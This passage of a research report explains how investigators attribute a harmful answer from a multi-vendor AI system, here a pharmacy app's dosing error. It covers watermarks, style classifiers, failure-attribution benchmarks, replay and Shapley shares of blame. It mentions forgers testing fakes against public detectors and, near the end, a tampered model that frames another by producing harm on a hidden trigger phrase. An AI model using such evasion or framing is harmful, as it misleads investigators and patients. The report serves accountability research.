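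Limiting access to the detector may also help, since a forger can use a public detector to check whether a fake is convincing. OpenAI instead attributes its restrictions to the risk of missed watermarks and false alarms. Restrictions also hinder people who need to check a text, and the February 2027 deadline will push companies towards opening their detectors. Companies could still limit how often each user may run a test, though the code guarantees unlimited free access to certain groups, including regulators, media and independent researchers.

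Stronger defences don't depend on word choices. X could store everything its model writes and search for the disputed text. Hamamoto calls this method reliable but "brutal for privacy". Because X would be searching its own records to defend itself, an investigator should also want a copy of the log's hashes held outside X. A digital signature on each draft would protect X better, but it covers only the exact draft. Once Y changes a word, the signature proves nothing unless someone produces the original draft.

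### Identifying a model by its style

If there is no watermark to test, an investigator can still ask whether the text reads like X's model. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to decide which of five chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini or DeepSeek) had written an answer. It was right 97.1% of the time on answers it hadn't seen, compared with 20% for guessing.

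A classifier still did well after the researchers shuffled the order of the words, so much of the evidence was in the choice of words. The models could also still be told apart after another model had rewritten, translated or summarised their answers. This suggests that models also differ in what they tend to mention, and that rewording doesn't remove this difference.

In the pharmacy case, a style match might reveal X's draft behind Y's wording, but the investigator would have to separate X's habits from Y's without knowing how much each had contributed. The rewriting tests avoided this problem because one outside model processed the answers of all five chatbots, so its habits were the same in every text and couldn't mislead the classifier. A classifier that must choose one name from a list will also name one model when two wrote the text together, or when the real author isn't on the list.

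The chatbots in the study are now several generations old. An investigator would need new samples from the exact versions in the app, with the same instructions and settings, which again requires good records. Even then, a change of settings can look like a change of author, as it did in Lu and colleagues' tests.

Some familiar signs of AI writing are common to AI models in general, so they may help to distinguish a model from a person, but not one vendor's model from another's. Anthropic mentions the construction "this isn't [X], it's [Y]" and frequent use of the word "quietly". Such signs are risky evidence even for distinguishing models from people. Hamamoto notes that detectors based on style have a documented bias against people who write in English as a second language, and that they get weaker as models improve.

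The dosage answer gives a style classifier almost no evidence of which model wrote it, because nearly any model or pharmacist would write "Adults may take up to eight tablets a day."

### Why an accurate match can be weak evidence

Even a very accurate classifier can be wrong more often than right when it attributes text to a rarely used vendor. Suppose the pharmacy company used two drafting models and has lost its log. Vendor W's model wrote 98% of the app's longer answers, and vendor X's, the fallback, wrote 2%. A style classifier identifies each vendor's text correctly 97% of the time and attributes one disputed answer to X.

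Out of 10,000 answers, X wrote 200, and the classifier recognises 194 of them. W wrote the other 9,800, and the classifier wrongly attributes 3% of these, or 294, to X. It therefore names X 488 times and is right in 194 cases, so the probability that X wrote the disputed answer is

194 / (194 + 294) ≈ 40%.

W is still the more likely author. The match raised the probability that X wrote the text from 2% to 40%, so it is useful as a lead, but an investigator who reported "97% certain" would be badly wrong.

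A second test can help. Suppose X's watermark detector, which flags 80% of X's answers and 1% of W's, also gives a positive result. The odds that X wrote the answer are then 80 times as high, and the probability rises to about 98%. This calculation assumes that the two tests' errors are independent. If X trained its model on W's text or W trained on X's, both tests might give wrong results for the same reason, and the second result would add much less.

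The 2% starting figure is X's share of all answers, but the investigator needs X's share of answers with a wrong dose. If X's model gives wrong doses ten times as often as W's, it wrote about 17% of the wrong answers, and the style match alone raises that to about 87%. Whether the match makes X the probable author therefore depends on the models' error rates, which neither the classifier nor the watermark can measure. The company would have to get those rates from its tests before release, and could do so only if it had recorded the results for each drafting model separately.

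## Finding the step where the response went wrong

Test results can show the pharmacy company how often each model gives a wrong dose, but not which model failed on the day of the overdose. Someone has to read the trace to find that out. Researchers call this task failure attribution, which means using the record of a failed run to identify the component and the step responsible.

The dosage answer could have gone wrong at X's draft, Y's rewrite or Z's approval, and a person could read all three in a minute. Other systems take more than a hundred steps to produce an answer, so researchers give the log to another language model, called a judge, and ask it to find the step where the response went wrong.

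Much of this work starts from Who&When, a dataset that Shaokun Zhang and colleagues published in 2025. It contains 184 failures from 127 systems in which several agents work together, each with a role such as planner, web searcher or programmer. Three experts each spent 23 to 31 hours labelling the failures and were unsure of 15% to 30% of them.

The experts were looking for the decisive error, a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, write this as a formula. Call the failed run *τ*, and let *τᵢ* be the run that would have followed if the agent at step *i* had acted correctly. Several steps may pass the test, and Who&When takes the earliest:

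*i*\* = min { *i* : *τᵢ* succeeds }.

Zhang's team tried three ways of using a judge. The judge can read the whole log at once and name the agent and step at fault. It can read one step at a time and stop at the first one it labels decisive. Or it can do a binary search, repeatedly choosing the half that contains the error until one step is left. A 128-step log takes seven choices, so a judge that gets each one right 90% of the time would find the step only 48% of the time.

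Reading the whole log was the most accurate way to identify the agent responsible for a failure, at 53.5%, while reading step by step was the most accurate way to identify the step where it went wrong, at 14.2%. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that some methods did worse than random guessing and advises developers to keep humans involved in failure attribution.

### Two rules that name different companies

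Applied to the overdose, the Who&When rule leads to X. Z could also have prevented the overdose, but X's mistake came first.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use a different rule for TraceElephant, their dataset of 220 failures. They attribute each failure to the point of no return, the earliest step after which every possible continuation of the run fails. After X wrote "eight", Y could still have corrected the number and Z could still have blocked the answer. The harmful answer became inevitable only when Z approved it, so this rule attributes the failure to Z. In a similar example, Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to a verifier that doesn't notice a fact another agent invented two steps earlier.

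In their explanation, but not in their formula, a later component takes the blame only if it was explicitly responsible for catching the mistake. If Z sold only a filter for abusive content, nobody after X had the job of checking the number, so the blame returns to X.

Without that condition, the formula can even select Y's step. Suppose Z's filter never blocks a wrong dose, but Y's model sometimes corrects one. Y's rewrite was then the last chance to avoid the harmful answer.

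| Rule | Assumption about the system | Company named |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest error whose correction prevents the harm | X could have written "four" | X |
| Point of no return | Z agreed to check doses | Z |
| Point of no return, considering each component's job | Z agreed only to screen for abuse, and Y only to edit | X |
| Point of no return, ignoring each component's job | Z never blocks wrong doses, but Y sometimes corrects them | Y |

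The trace is identical in all four rows, so each vendor can clear itself by choosing a suitable reading of a published definition. An investigator should settle on one reading before looking for the culprit. The investigator also needs the contracts, because the log doesn't show what Z had agreed to check.

The definition of success also matters. If success means that the patient learns the right limit, failure was inevitable once Y passed on the wrong number, because Z blocking the answer would not have told the patient the limit.

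Experts disagree about which step caused a failure even when no company's money is at stake. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts marked every step they considered a cause of failure in 289 logs, and they differed in up to about 60% of cases. For example, an analyst who expects the agents to search the web first blames a different step from an analyst who would accept writing code first. The researchers argue that several answers can be valid at once, and that judges have scored badly mainly because benchmarks accept only one.

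Part of that disagreement may come from the instructions, since In and colleagues deliberately gave the experts no viewpoint to adopt. Chen and colleagues' annotators had a definite rule and the complete inputs, and they agreed fairly well, scoring 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A clear rule seems to help annotators agree, but it may still be the wrong rule for assigning blame.

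### What the 2026 methods achieve

EMFA, the method in Liao and colleagues' paper, published in October, starts where the failure becomes visible and works backwards to find the steps that supplied the wrong information. It then goes through those steps in order and marks where an error enters, spreads or disappears. A separate search looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. At most four candidates remain, and GPT-4o judges which one, if corrected, would have prevented the failure.

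On Who&When, EMFA found the right step in 32.8% of the 58 failures from a hand-built system and 50.0% of the 126 from automatically assembled ones. If several corrections might have saved the run, EMFA applies fixed principles to separate the step that introduced an error from those that passed it on. Other rules settle questions such as whether to blame the author of a plan or the agent that carried it out. In a dispute between companies, a rule like that could decide the outcome, so an investigator who uses such a tool should disclose its rules.

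In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to find the agent and step responsible for a failure, instead of prompting a large one. ASCon converts each step into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It combines these with separate information about what came before and after, and with the behaviour of the agent that took the step. The researchers trained it on 3,208 failures from the TracerTraj dataset. On 790 other failures from that dataset, it identified the right agent 81.0% of the time and the right step 63.3% of the time.

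Those figures fell to 45.7% and 20.1% when Jiang and colleagues tested ASCon on Who&When without retraining it. ASCon was more useful there as an aid to a much larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose step accuracy rose from 22.3% to 43.5% when they added ASCon's predictions to the log.

The most recent of these methods, from November, mainly reduces how much the judge has to read. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from the final result and follows handovers between agents, along with distinctive numbers and phrases that recur in the log. The judge gets the linked steps in detail and only an outline of the rest. *CoLFA* used 66% to 90% fewer tokens than the most accurate competing method in each main test, but the judge can't name a step that the selection left out.

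CoLFA found 44.6% to 46.7% of the decisive steps on Who&When, depending on the judge. Luo and colleagues also tested it on LongRCA, a set of 1,140 failures averaging 156 steps, where it found only 21.8% with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the judge and 23.6% with GLM-5.3-Flash. About a third of its answers there were within five steps of the decisive step.

| Method | Failures tested | Judge | Correct answer supplied | Right agent | Right step |
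|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMFA | Who&When, hand-built (58) | GPT-4o | No | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| EMFA | Who&When, automatic (126) | GPT-4o | No | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| ASCon | TracerTraj (790) | Its own small model | No | 81.0% | 63.3% |
| ASCon | Who&When (184) | Its own small model | No | 45.7% | 20.1% |
| CoLFA | Who&When (184) | GLM-5.3-Flash | Yes | 66.3% | 46.7% |
| CoLFA | Who&When (184) | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Yes | 69.6% | 46.2% |
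| CoLFA | LongRCA (1,140) | GLM-5.3-Flash | No | 52.3% | 23.6% |

The scores in this table aren't comparable, so the table isn't a ranking. EMFA's two step results average 44.6% over all 184 failures, almost the same as CoLFA's. But on this dataset Luo and colleagues told the judge the correct answer to each task, and Liao and colleagues did not. In Chen and colleagues' tests, one method's step accuracy fell from 30.3% to 26.1% without the correct answers.

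The choice of judge also affects accuracy, and a newer judge isn't always better. EMFA's step accuracy fell to 24.6% and 40.5% on the two parts of Who&When when DeepSeek-V4-Flash replaced GPT-4o. Scores for CHIEF, an older method, differ widely between papers. Liao and colleagues list its step accuracy on the hand-built failures as 29.3%. Luo and colleagues reran it with two other judges and got 13.8% and 10.3%, although their judges had the correct answers.

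Despite real progress since 2025, the best of these methods still name the wrong agent in about three out of ten Who&When failures. In the pharmacy case, that could mean accusing the wrong company, so a judge's answer is only a reason to look at a step more closely. The investigator has one advantage in knowing from the label that the correct limit is four.

### Errors that researchers planted

ASCon's sharp fall on Who&When may be related to the failures it was trained on. *AgenTracer*, the paper that introduced TracerTraj, describes producing these failures by replaying runs with changes and by planting faults. Planting faults is attractive because the researchers know the right answer without paying experts to find it.

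*Who&When Pro* applies the idea on a large scale. It replayed successful runs up to some step, planted one error in each and let them continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), it kept only the runs that then failed. This produced 12,326 failures, each with a known decisive error.

But planting an error can leave its own traces. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined 311 of these runs from an agent that plays text games. In all but one, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the planted error, so picking the last step with any reasoning was correct 99.7% of the time.

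Judges trained on these runs scored at least 99.7%, while GPT-4.1, without that training, scored 58.8%. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error, GPT-4.1 lost about 4 points, but the trained judges lost between 31 and 99. The trained judges had learned to detect where the reasoning stops, which doesn't help find the error in a real failure.

On another benchmark, called AFTraj, a simple classifier that saw only the words of one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1 at 50.3% accuracy. The classifier did better on planted errors (65.7% against 48.1%), but GPT-4.1 did better on errors that agents had made by themselves (54.5% against 20.0%).

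Nobody has shown that clues like these explain ASCon's fall, and Who&When also contains different systems and tasks. Still, the pharmacy company should be careful about training a judge on the faults it planted in its own pre-release tests. The judge might become very good at spotting planted faults while remaining poor at spotting X's real mistakes.

### Rerunning the system instead of reading about it

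*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) objects that a judge that only reads a log can mistake a coincidence for a cause. The objection applies to EMFA's final check, because GPT-4o only predicts how the corrected run would go, without executing it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to restore the system to the disputed step, change one thing and let it continue.

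In a counterfactual replay of the dosage answer, the investigator would change "eight" to "four" in X's saved draft and run Y and Z again. The investigator should also rerun Y and Z on the original draft. If they now correct or block "eight" most of the time, the replay isn't reproducing the conditions of the overdose, and a harmless result with "four" proves little.

Replays have improved attribution only modestly so far. When Chen and colleagues let a judge rerun the system from suspicious steps, the judge's accuracy at identifying the faulty step rose from 30.3% to 33.3%.

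Replays from a saved state can also go wrong in a way that is easy to miss. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test system whose tools failed at random 20% of the time, then restored each state five times. The five replays always agreed with one another, but in 20 of the 24 cases they differed from the original run. The saved state had left out the system's position in its sequence of random numbers, so all five replays continued in the same wrong way. Restoring that position removed the differences.

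The pharmacy company can't save the random numbers inside X's or Y's servers, so an exact replay will often be impossible. The company can still run the edited and unedited versions many times and compare how often each ends in a harmful answer. But Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not use a language model in their experiment or measure how much an imperfect replay changes a model's behaviour.

### When parts of the trace are missing

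Who&When contains what the agents wrote, but not the instructions and other input that each one received. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers can't reliably attribute at least 21% of its failures for this reason. To measure the effect, they removed parts of their own, more complete traces:

| What the judge could read | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| No description of the system and its settings | 57% | 23% |
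| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

The loss would be serious in the pharmacy case. The outputs show that X wrote a warning that is missing from Y's version. Only Y's input could show that the pharmacy company had ordered Y to cut every answer to one sentence, so a judge without that input has good reason to blame Y.

Zhu and Pu (2026), in *TelemetrySuffBench*, studied an error that becomes visible only several steps after it is made. In a medical version of their set-up, one model would record the wrong product code. Software would later look up that code correctly and give the patient the limit for a different medicine.

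With full logs, five judges found the original error in 33.8% to 97.2% of cases. Zhu and Pu then reduced the logs to generic fields compatible with OpenTelemetry. The judges still detected nearly every failure, but they found its origin at most 0.5% of the time. In 99.0% of their answers, they pointed to the later step where the damage appeared. Removing only the content of the components' decisions reduced every judge's accuracy to zero.

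The researchers used artificial logs and chose the OpenTelemetry fields conservatively. A company that also saves the optional text of prompts and answers should do better. But the pattern held on 218 real failures from Chen and colleagues' dataset, where the judges found the decisive step in 9.6% to 24.3% of cases with the text and in none without it.

With an incomplete log, an honest judge should sometimes decline to answer. Zhu and Pu tested this with pairs of logs that looked identical but had different origins, so that no one could tell from the log where the error began. They told the judges to report insufficient evidence in such cases. The table covers the more detailed of these ambiguous logs:

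| Judge | Named an origin anyway | With an instruction to eliminate the alternatives first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.4% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 38.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 100% | 100% |

The extra instruction also made GPT-5.6 Sol decline to answer more often when the evidence was sufficient, in 34.0% of those cases instead of 24.3%.

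These may be the most important results in this research for an investigation that involves several companies, because some of the evidence will usually be out of reach on another company's servers. The investigator can test any judge in a similar way before relying on it, by deleting the entries that distinguish X's mistake from Y's. If the judge still names one of them, its answer is a guess.

### From failed tasks to harmful text

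None of these studies tested a judge on harmful text written by several vendors' models. Who&When and TraceElephant mostly contain questions that require web research, though TraceElephant also includes some software repairs. Each task's result is either right or wrong, and one operator usually runs the whole system. Chen and colleagues could record every input and output by placing their own software between the agents and the models. A pharmacy company can record its own calls the same way, but it can't record what happens inside X's service.

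The wrong step should be easier to find in the pharmacy app's short trace than in a log of 156 steps. A judge guessing among three steps would be right a third of the time. The company therefore can't use the published accuracies to predict how often a judge would be right about its app, and would have to measure this on the app's past failures.

A system can also produce harmful text when it succeeds at its task. If a user asks for a convincing scam email and the system writes one, every component may have worked as intended, in which case there is no failed step to find. The investigator first has to decide what the system should have done, such as refuse. That decision could shift the blame from the model that wrote the email to the filter that passed it, or to whoever wrote the system's instructions.

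Missing safeguards cause a similar problem. The pharmacy company's software never compared the dose with the label, so the log has no entry for that check. A judge that must pick a recorded step can name X, Y or Z but not the missing check. EMFA looks for omitted actions, but only those that the task or the agents' instructions imply. An investigator should compare the log with a list of the checks the system was supposed to have, and ask whether that list was adequate.

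Some failures have no decisive step. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this diffuse causation, where the harm comes from the interaction of many individually reasonable actions and better records don't help. For example, the patient with a cold and a headache got two doses that were each correct but dangerous together, and changing either answer would have prevented the overdose. A judge that has to name the earliest step that could have prevented the harm would blame whichever model the orchestrator called first.

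## Dividing responsibility among the models

In the dosage case, the models from X, Y and Z may all have contributed to the overdose. If they did, naming only one would be wrong, and an investigator would have to work out how much each contributed. There are several ways to calculate this, and they can give quite different results from the same evidence.

### The but-for test and its gaps

The law usually starts with the but-for test, under which an act caused an injury if the injury would not have happened without the act. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) describes it as perhaps the most widely used test of causation in injury cases. X's wrong number and Z's approval both pass the test.

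However, the test can't divide responsibility among the models. If the overdose required X's wrong number, Y's deletion and Z's approval, each of them counts as a full cause.

In other cases the test finds no cause. Suppose the pharmacy company adds a second filter, from vendor V. To avoid blocking correct answers, the app blocks an answer only if both filters object. Both filters approve "eight tablets". Z and V can each truthfully say that the patient would have received the answer even if their own filter had objected.

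The but-for test also goes wrong when a second cause would have produced the same result without the first. In an example Halpern discusses, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, so under the test her throw is not a cause.

An app can have this problem if it sends each question to two drafting models, from X and W, and shows whichever answer arrives first. If both write "eight" and X's arrives first, X can argue that the patient would otherwise have read W's answer. That is true if X's model had written nothing, but if it had written "four", the patient would have been safe. The result therefore depends on what one imagines the model doing instead, and every method below has the same difficulty.

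### Actual causation

Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed a definition of "actual cause" that handles these cases. It starts from a causal model, which lists the relevant facts and states how each depends on the others. For the two filters, one such rule is "the patient receives the answer unless Z and V both object". An event is an actual cause of the harm if it passes three checks:

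1. The event and the harm both happened.
2. There is some setting of the other facts in which the harm occurs with the event and doesn't occur without it. In that setting, the event must still lead to the harm if one restores any of the steps between them to what really happened.
3. The description of the event contains nothing superfluous. "Z approved the answer and the patient sneezed" fails this check.

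To test whether Z's approval is a cause, imagine that V had objected. The patient then receives the answer if Z approves but not if Z objects, so Z's approval is a cause. By the same reasoning, V's approval is also a cause.

If W's drafting model had stayed silent, the harm would have depended on X's answer, so X's answer is a cause. If X's drafting model had stayed silent instead, W's answer would have harmed the patient. But in reality the app never showed W's answer, and restoring that fact removes the harm, so W's answer fails the second check.

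These verdicts hold only within the chosen causal model. Halpern points out that a causal model of a forest fire can't identify an unattended campfire as the cause if it has no variable for campfires. Similarly, a causal model that covers only the three calls to X, Y and Z can't identify the pharmacy company's missing label check. Halpern considers this dependence an advantage, because it shifts the argument to which causal model describes the world better. The dependence also gives the company that draws up the causal model a good deal of influence over the result.

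### Degree of responsibility

An event either is an actual cause or isn't. To distinguish larger contributions from smaller ones, Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a degree of responsibility:

1 / (*k* + 1)

*k* is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change for the harm to depend on this component alone. Anything that isn't a cause has 0 responsibility.

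With two filters that must both object, one other verdict has to change before Z's becomes critical, so *k* is 1 and each filter's degree is 1/2. An app might instead have five filters and follow the majority. If all five approve, two verdicts must change before any other becomes critical, so each filter's degree is 1/3. If only three approve, each of their verdicts is already critical, so each of those three filters has a degree of 1. In Chockler and Halpern's own example, an election, each supporter of the winner has a degree of 1/6 after an 11–0 vote and 1 after a 6–5 vote.

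These numbers aren't shares of responsibility, because they don't have to add up to 1. In the case with two filters, X's degree is 1, because a correct number would have prevented the overdose whatever the filters did, and the three degrees add up to 2. In the original case with one filter, X and Z each have a degree of 1, so the degrees don't help divide responsibility between them.

Parties can also have equal degrees of responsibility even when preventing the outcome depended more on one of them. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) describes a case with three parties, in which the third could have prevented the outcome together with either of the others. All three have a degree of 1/2, although the first two could not have prevented the outcome without the third. The Shapley value, discussed below, would give the third party 2/3 and the others 1/6 each.

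### Replaying the system with a safe reference

All these definitions assume that the investigator knows what would have happened otherwise. With language models, the only way to find out is to run them, and the outcome varies from run to run. The investigator therefore needs counterfactual replay, this time swapping whole components instead of one word in a draft.

The investigator first chooses a safe reference for each component. For X's model, it could be a set of drafts approved by a pharmacist. For Y's, it could be a program that passes the draft on unchanged, and for Z's, a filter with a good record on doses. The investigator then swaps one component for its reference, leaves the others in place, runs the patient's question many times and counts the harmful answers. The swap may also change the other components' outputs, since a new draft gives Y's and Z's components different text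 to work on, and the measured effect includes those changes.

The investigator again needs comparison runs with nothing changed, which Canale and Soulis (2026) call a placebo in *ReplayRCA*. In their benchmark, an AI model reads the record of another agent's failed run and proposes one replacement action. The agent then continues five times from the replacement and five times from its original action, and the score is the difference in success rates. On 62 failures, the best model, Grok 4.7, scored 51.3 percentage points. Canale and Soulis warn that an effective correction need not be at the point where the failure began. In the dosage case, a better filter might prevent the overdose every time even if the error did not start with Z.

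Replay without a placebo can easily give misleading results. *CausalFlow* (2026) gives a step the full score if at least one replacement turns the failure into a success. This rule makes sense only for a program that behaves the same way every time. Suppose the pharmacy app gives a harmless answer in 20% of runs with all its real components in place. Ten runs with a replacement that has no effect would then have an 89% chance of including at least one harmless answer, which would give the step the full score.

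Asking a language model to predict the result of the replay takes less computation than running it, but it doesn't work well. In *Agents that Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared such predictions with real runs in which they had removed some of the agents. On planning tasks based on the game Minecraft, the predictions were wrong in 30% to 52% of cases. In most of these cases, the model predicted that the system would succeed, but it failed.

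### Shares that add up

The next table gives invented harm rates for the dosage case. Each rate is the proportion of runs that end in a harmful answer when the listed components are real and references replace the rest.

| Real components | Harm rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| X's drafting model | 0.10 |
| Y's rewriting model | 0.05 |
| Z's filter | 0 |
| X and Y | 0.40 |
| X and Z | 0.20 |
| Y and Z | 0.15 |
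| X, Y and Z | 0.80 |

The simplest calculation starts with the full system and replaces one component at a time. Replacing X's model lowers the harm rate from 0.80 to 0.15, an effect of 0.65. The effect is 0.60 for Y and 0.40 for Z. The three effects add up to 1.65, about twice the full system's harm rate of 0.80, because harm that required two or three of the components counts once for each.

Starting from the references and adding one real component has the opposite problem. The effects are 0.10, 0.05 and 0, which leaves most of the harm unexplained.

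The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is a compromise between these extremes. It starts with references everywhere and brings in the real components one by one, in every possible order. The order is only a matter of bookkeeping, since in each run the drafting model still goes first and the filter last. A component's value is the average amount it adds to the harm rate. For X:

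| Order of introduction | Rate before X | Rate after X | X adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| X, Z, Y | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Y, X, Z | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Z, X, Y | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Y, Z, X | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Z, Y, X | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.65 |

The additions come to 2.05, and dividing by six gives X a value of about 0.342. The same calculation gives Y 0.292 and Z 0.167. The three values add up to 0.80 because the harm rate rises from 0 to 0.80 in every order. X's share of the harm is therefore 43%, Y's is 36% and Z's is 21%.

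For *n* components, the general formula is

*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ].

The sum covers every set *S* of components that leaves out component *i*, |*S*| is the number of components in the set, and *v* is the harm rate when exactly those components are real.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) tested this approach on an artificial system that fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. The Shapley estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for those two steps and about 0 for a third, irrelevant one. They added up to 0.909, almost exactly the correct total of 0.91, whereas effects measured one step at a time added up to more than that.

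The Shapley value requires a harm rate for every combination of components, which means eight rates for three components and 1,024 for ten. Replacing one component at a time takes 11 sets of runs for a system of ten, and Feng and colleagues use this method instead to measure how much each model adds to a system's performance. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, the two methods ranked agents in fairly similar orders, with average correlations between 0.66 and 0.82. On one set of office tasks, where two agents had the same job, the correlation fell to between 0.10 and 0.50. Replacing one component at a time gives little credit to either of two interchangeable agents, for the same reason that neither filter is responsible under the but-for test.

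With only three models, an investigator doesn't need the shortcut. The harder problem is getting enough runs. With 100 runs of each combination, the difference of 0.05 between X's value and Y's has a margin of error of about 0.064, so Y's true value could be larger than X's. With 1,000 runs of each, or 8,000 in total, the margin falls to about 0.020.

### How the reference changes the result

The shares also depend heavily on the references. The first row of the next table uses the same reference for Z's filter as above, which still lets through harmful answers in 40% of runs when X's and Y's models are real. The other rows change only that reference.

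| Reference for Z's filter | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| The imperfect filter used above | 0.342 | 0.292 | 0.167 |
| A filter that blocks every harmful answer | 0.250 | 0.225 | 0.325 |
| No filter, assuming Z's never blocks a wrong dose | 0.425 | 0.375 | 0 |

Z has the smallest share in the first row, the largest in the second and none in the third. Each row corresponds to a legitimate question, but the third is the most favorable to Z. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes the general point that choosing which agents to keep or remove doesn't fully define what one is measuring.

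Lu and colleagues found a similar effect in MDTeamGPT, a system in which several AI agents with medical roles discuss a case. They ranked the agents by their effect on a test of medical ethics. Giving the three highest-ranked agents a different language model raised the ethics score by 4 percentage points, while removing three agents lowered it by 4.6. The results also depended on which outcome was measured. Replacing the model behind the "Specialist" agent improved the ethics score by 0.06 but slightly reduced diagnostic accuracy. If an investigator of the dosage answer counted only wrong numbers as harmful, Y's share of responsibility would fall, because deleting a warning doesn't change the number.

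Using the same stand-in for every model could limit the argument. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) replaces every absent agent with a fixed baseline policy. This would prevent a company from choosing a convenient reference for itself, but a model that is harmless as a drafter could be useless as a filter. A better reference for the pharmacy case is a component that does what the vendor promised. If Z agreed to check doses, the reference should be a filter that checks them properly. If Z agreed only to screen for abuse, the reference should be a good abuse filter, which would also approve "eight tablets", so Z's share would be close to zero.

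### Missing versions and failures to act

The investigator can calculate these rates only if the models from the day of the overdose are still available. If X has withdrawn its version, the investigator can use the saved draft instead, but the results will then apply only to that draft and won't show how often X's model makes such mistakes. Saved text can't replace Y's or Z's model, because the replay has to show how each would respond to drafts it never received. The pharmacy company should ask its vendors to keep old versions available for investigations, just as it asks them to keep their records.

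A model version that is available may still behave differently from one run to the next. Shah notes that commercial services can vary even at a temperature of zero, for example because the number of requests they process together affects the arithmetic. Shah therefore reports how often a replay reproduces the original actions. A low rate would be a reason to distrust the shares of responsibility.

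A deeper objection is that the Shapley calculation treats X's model, which wrote a false number, the same way as Z's filter, which only failed to stop it. There is a good argument for treating them alike, since the pharmacy company bought the filter to stop harmful answers, and if failures to act never counted, no filter could be responsible for anything. But without some limit, the calculation could also assign a share of responsibility to every other filter the company might have bought.

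Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, set that limit by counting a failure to act only if somebody had a registered duty to act. Their method represents the missing action as a variable in the causal model, so a halt command that nobody sent can be a cause of a robot accident. In the pharmacy app example, the missing label check would count if the company had a duty to perform one. The company would then be a fourth party in the calculation, which so far has divided all the harm among the company's suppliers.

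### Why a causal share is not a share of blame

X could accept that its model accounts for 43% of the harm and still deny that it deserves 43% of the blame. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) draws on psychological theories that separate judgments of cause from judgments of blame. Contributing to harm isn't enough to make a party responsible for it, and a responsible party may still have an excuse or a justification.

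Duty is one reason for the difference. Du and Chen kept the causal facts of their test incidents fixed and changed only the standard each party had to meet. This reversed the finding of culpability in 69.8% of cases. They conclude that a verdict should always be reported with the standard used to reach it.

Foresight is another. Chockler and Halpern define a degree of blame as the average degree of responsibility across the situations a party considered possible, weighted by how likely the party thought each one was. Suppose Z believed there was a 90% chance that the pharmacy company checked every dose itself. In that situation a wrong dose would never reach the patient, and Z's degree of responsibility would be 0. In the other 10%, it would be 1. For an answer with a wrong dose, Z's degree of blame is therefore

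0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1.

If the company had told Z that nobody else would check, the figure would be 1. Chockler and Halpern add that a court may care more about what a party should have known than about what it believed, in which case Z couldn't reduce its blame by failing to ask whether anyone else would check.

To be responsible, a party also needs control over the outcome. *Beyond Personhood* (Dai, 2024) uses three conditions for moral responsibility from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. An agent must face a morally significant choice, be able to judge the options, and have control over which one it chooses. Dai argues that AI systems don't meet these conditions, but the companies behind them often can.

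In the pharmacy case, the question of control mainly concerns Y, whose model may have cut the warning because the company told it to write one sentence. The investigator can test this by running Y's model without that instruction. If the model then does as well as the reference, the 0.292 in the calculation measures the effect of the company's instruction, and Y has a strong case for bearing none of that share.

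Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, object that methods based on actual causation and Shapley values tend to blame whoever contributes most to a task. A drafting model has more opportunities to make a harmful mistake than a filter does, simply because it writes the text. Their alternative compares an action with another one that the party could have taken:

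blameworthiness = max(0, *P*(harm | action) − *P*(harm | alternative)).

They judge specific failures by what the AI should have known. If an AI makes an avoidable error without asking a human for help, they hold responsible both the AI and whoever designed the mechanism for asking, which for the pharmacy app is the pharmacy company. They also assign less blame if the action saved money or time. This is harder to accept, because an injured patient may not see why the company should be less to blame when its app was cheaper than a pharmacist.

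Du and Chen provide the clearest evidence that a party can cause harm without being to blame for it. In their experiment, an attacker followed the rule "cause harm if the victim's message is present, and otherwise behave". The victim had done nothing wrong, but it was a but-for cause because the harm would not have happened without its message. The attack raised the victim's causal responsibility to the maximum in all 600 incidents. Du and Chen count a party as culpable only if it also broke a duty, so they never found the victim culpable. A tampered model in the pharmacy app could frame X in the same way, by giving wrong doses only when X's draft contains some harmless phrase. An investigator who relied on replay alone would see the harm disappear whenever X's draft was replaced, and would blame X.

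### What experiments have measured so far

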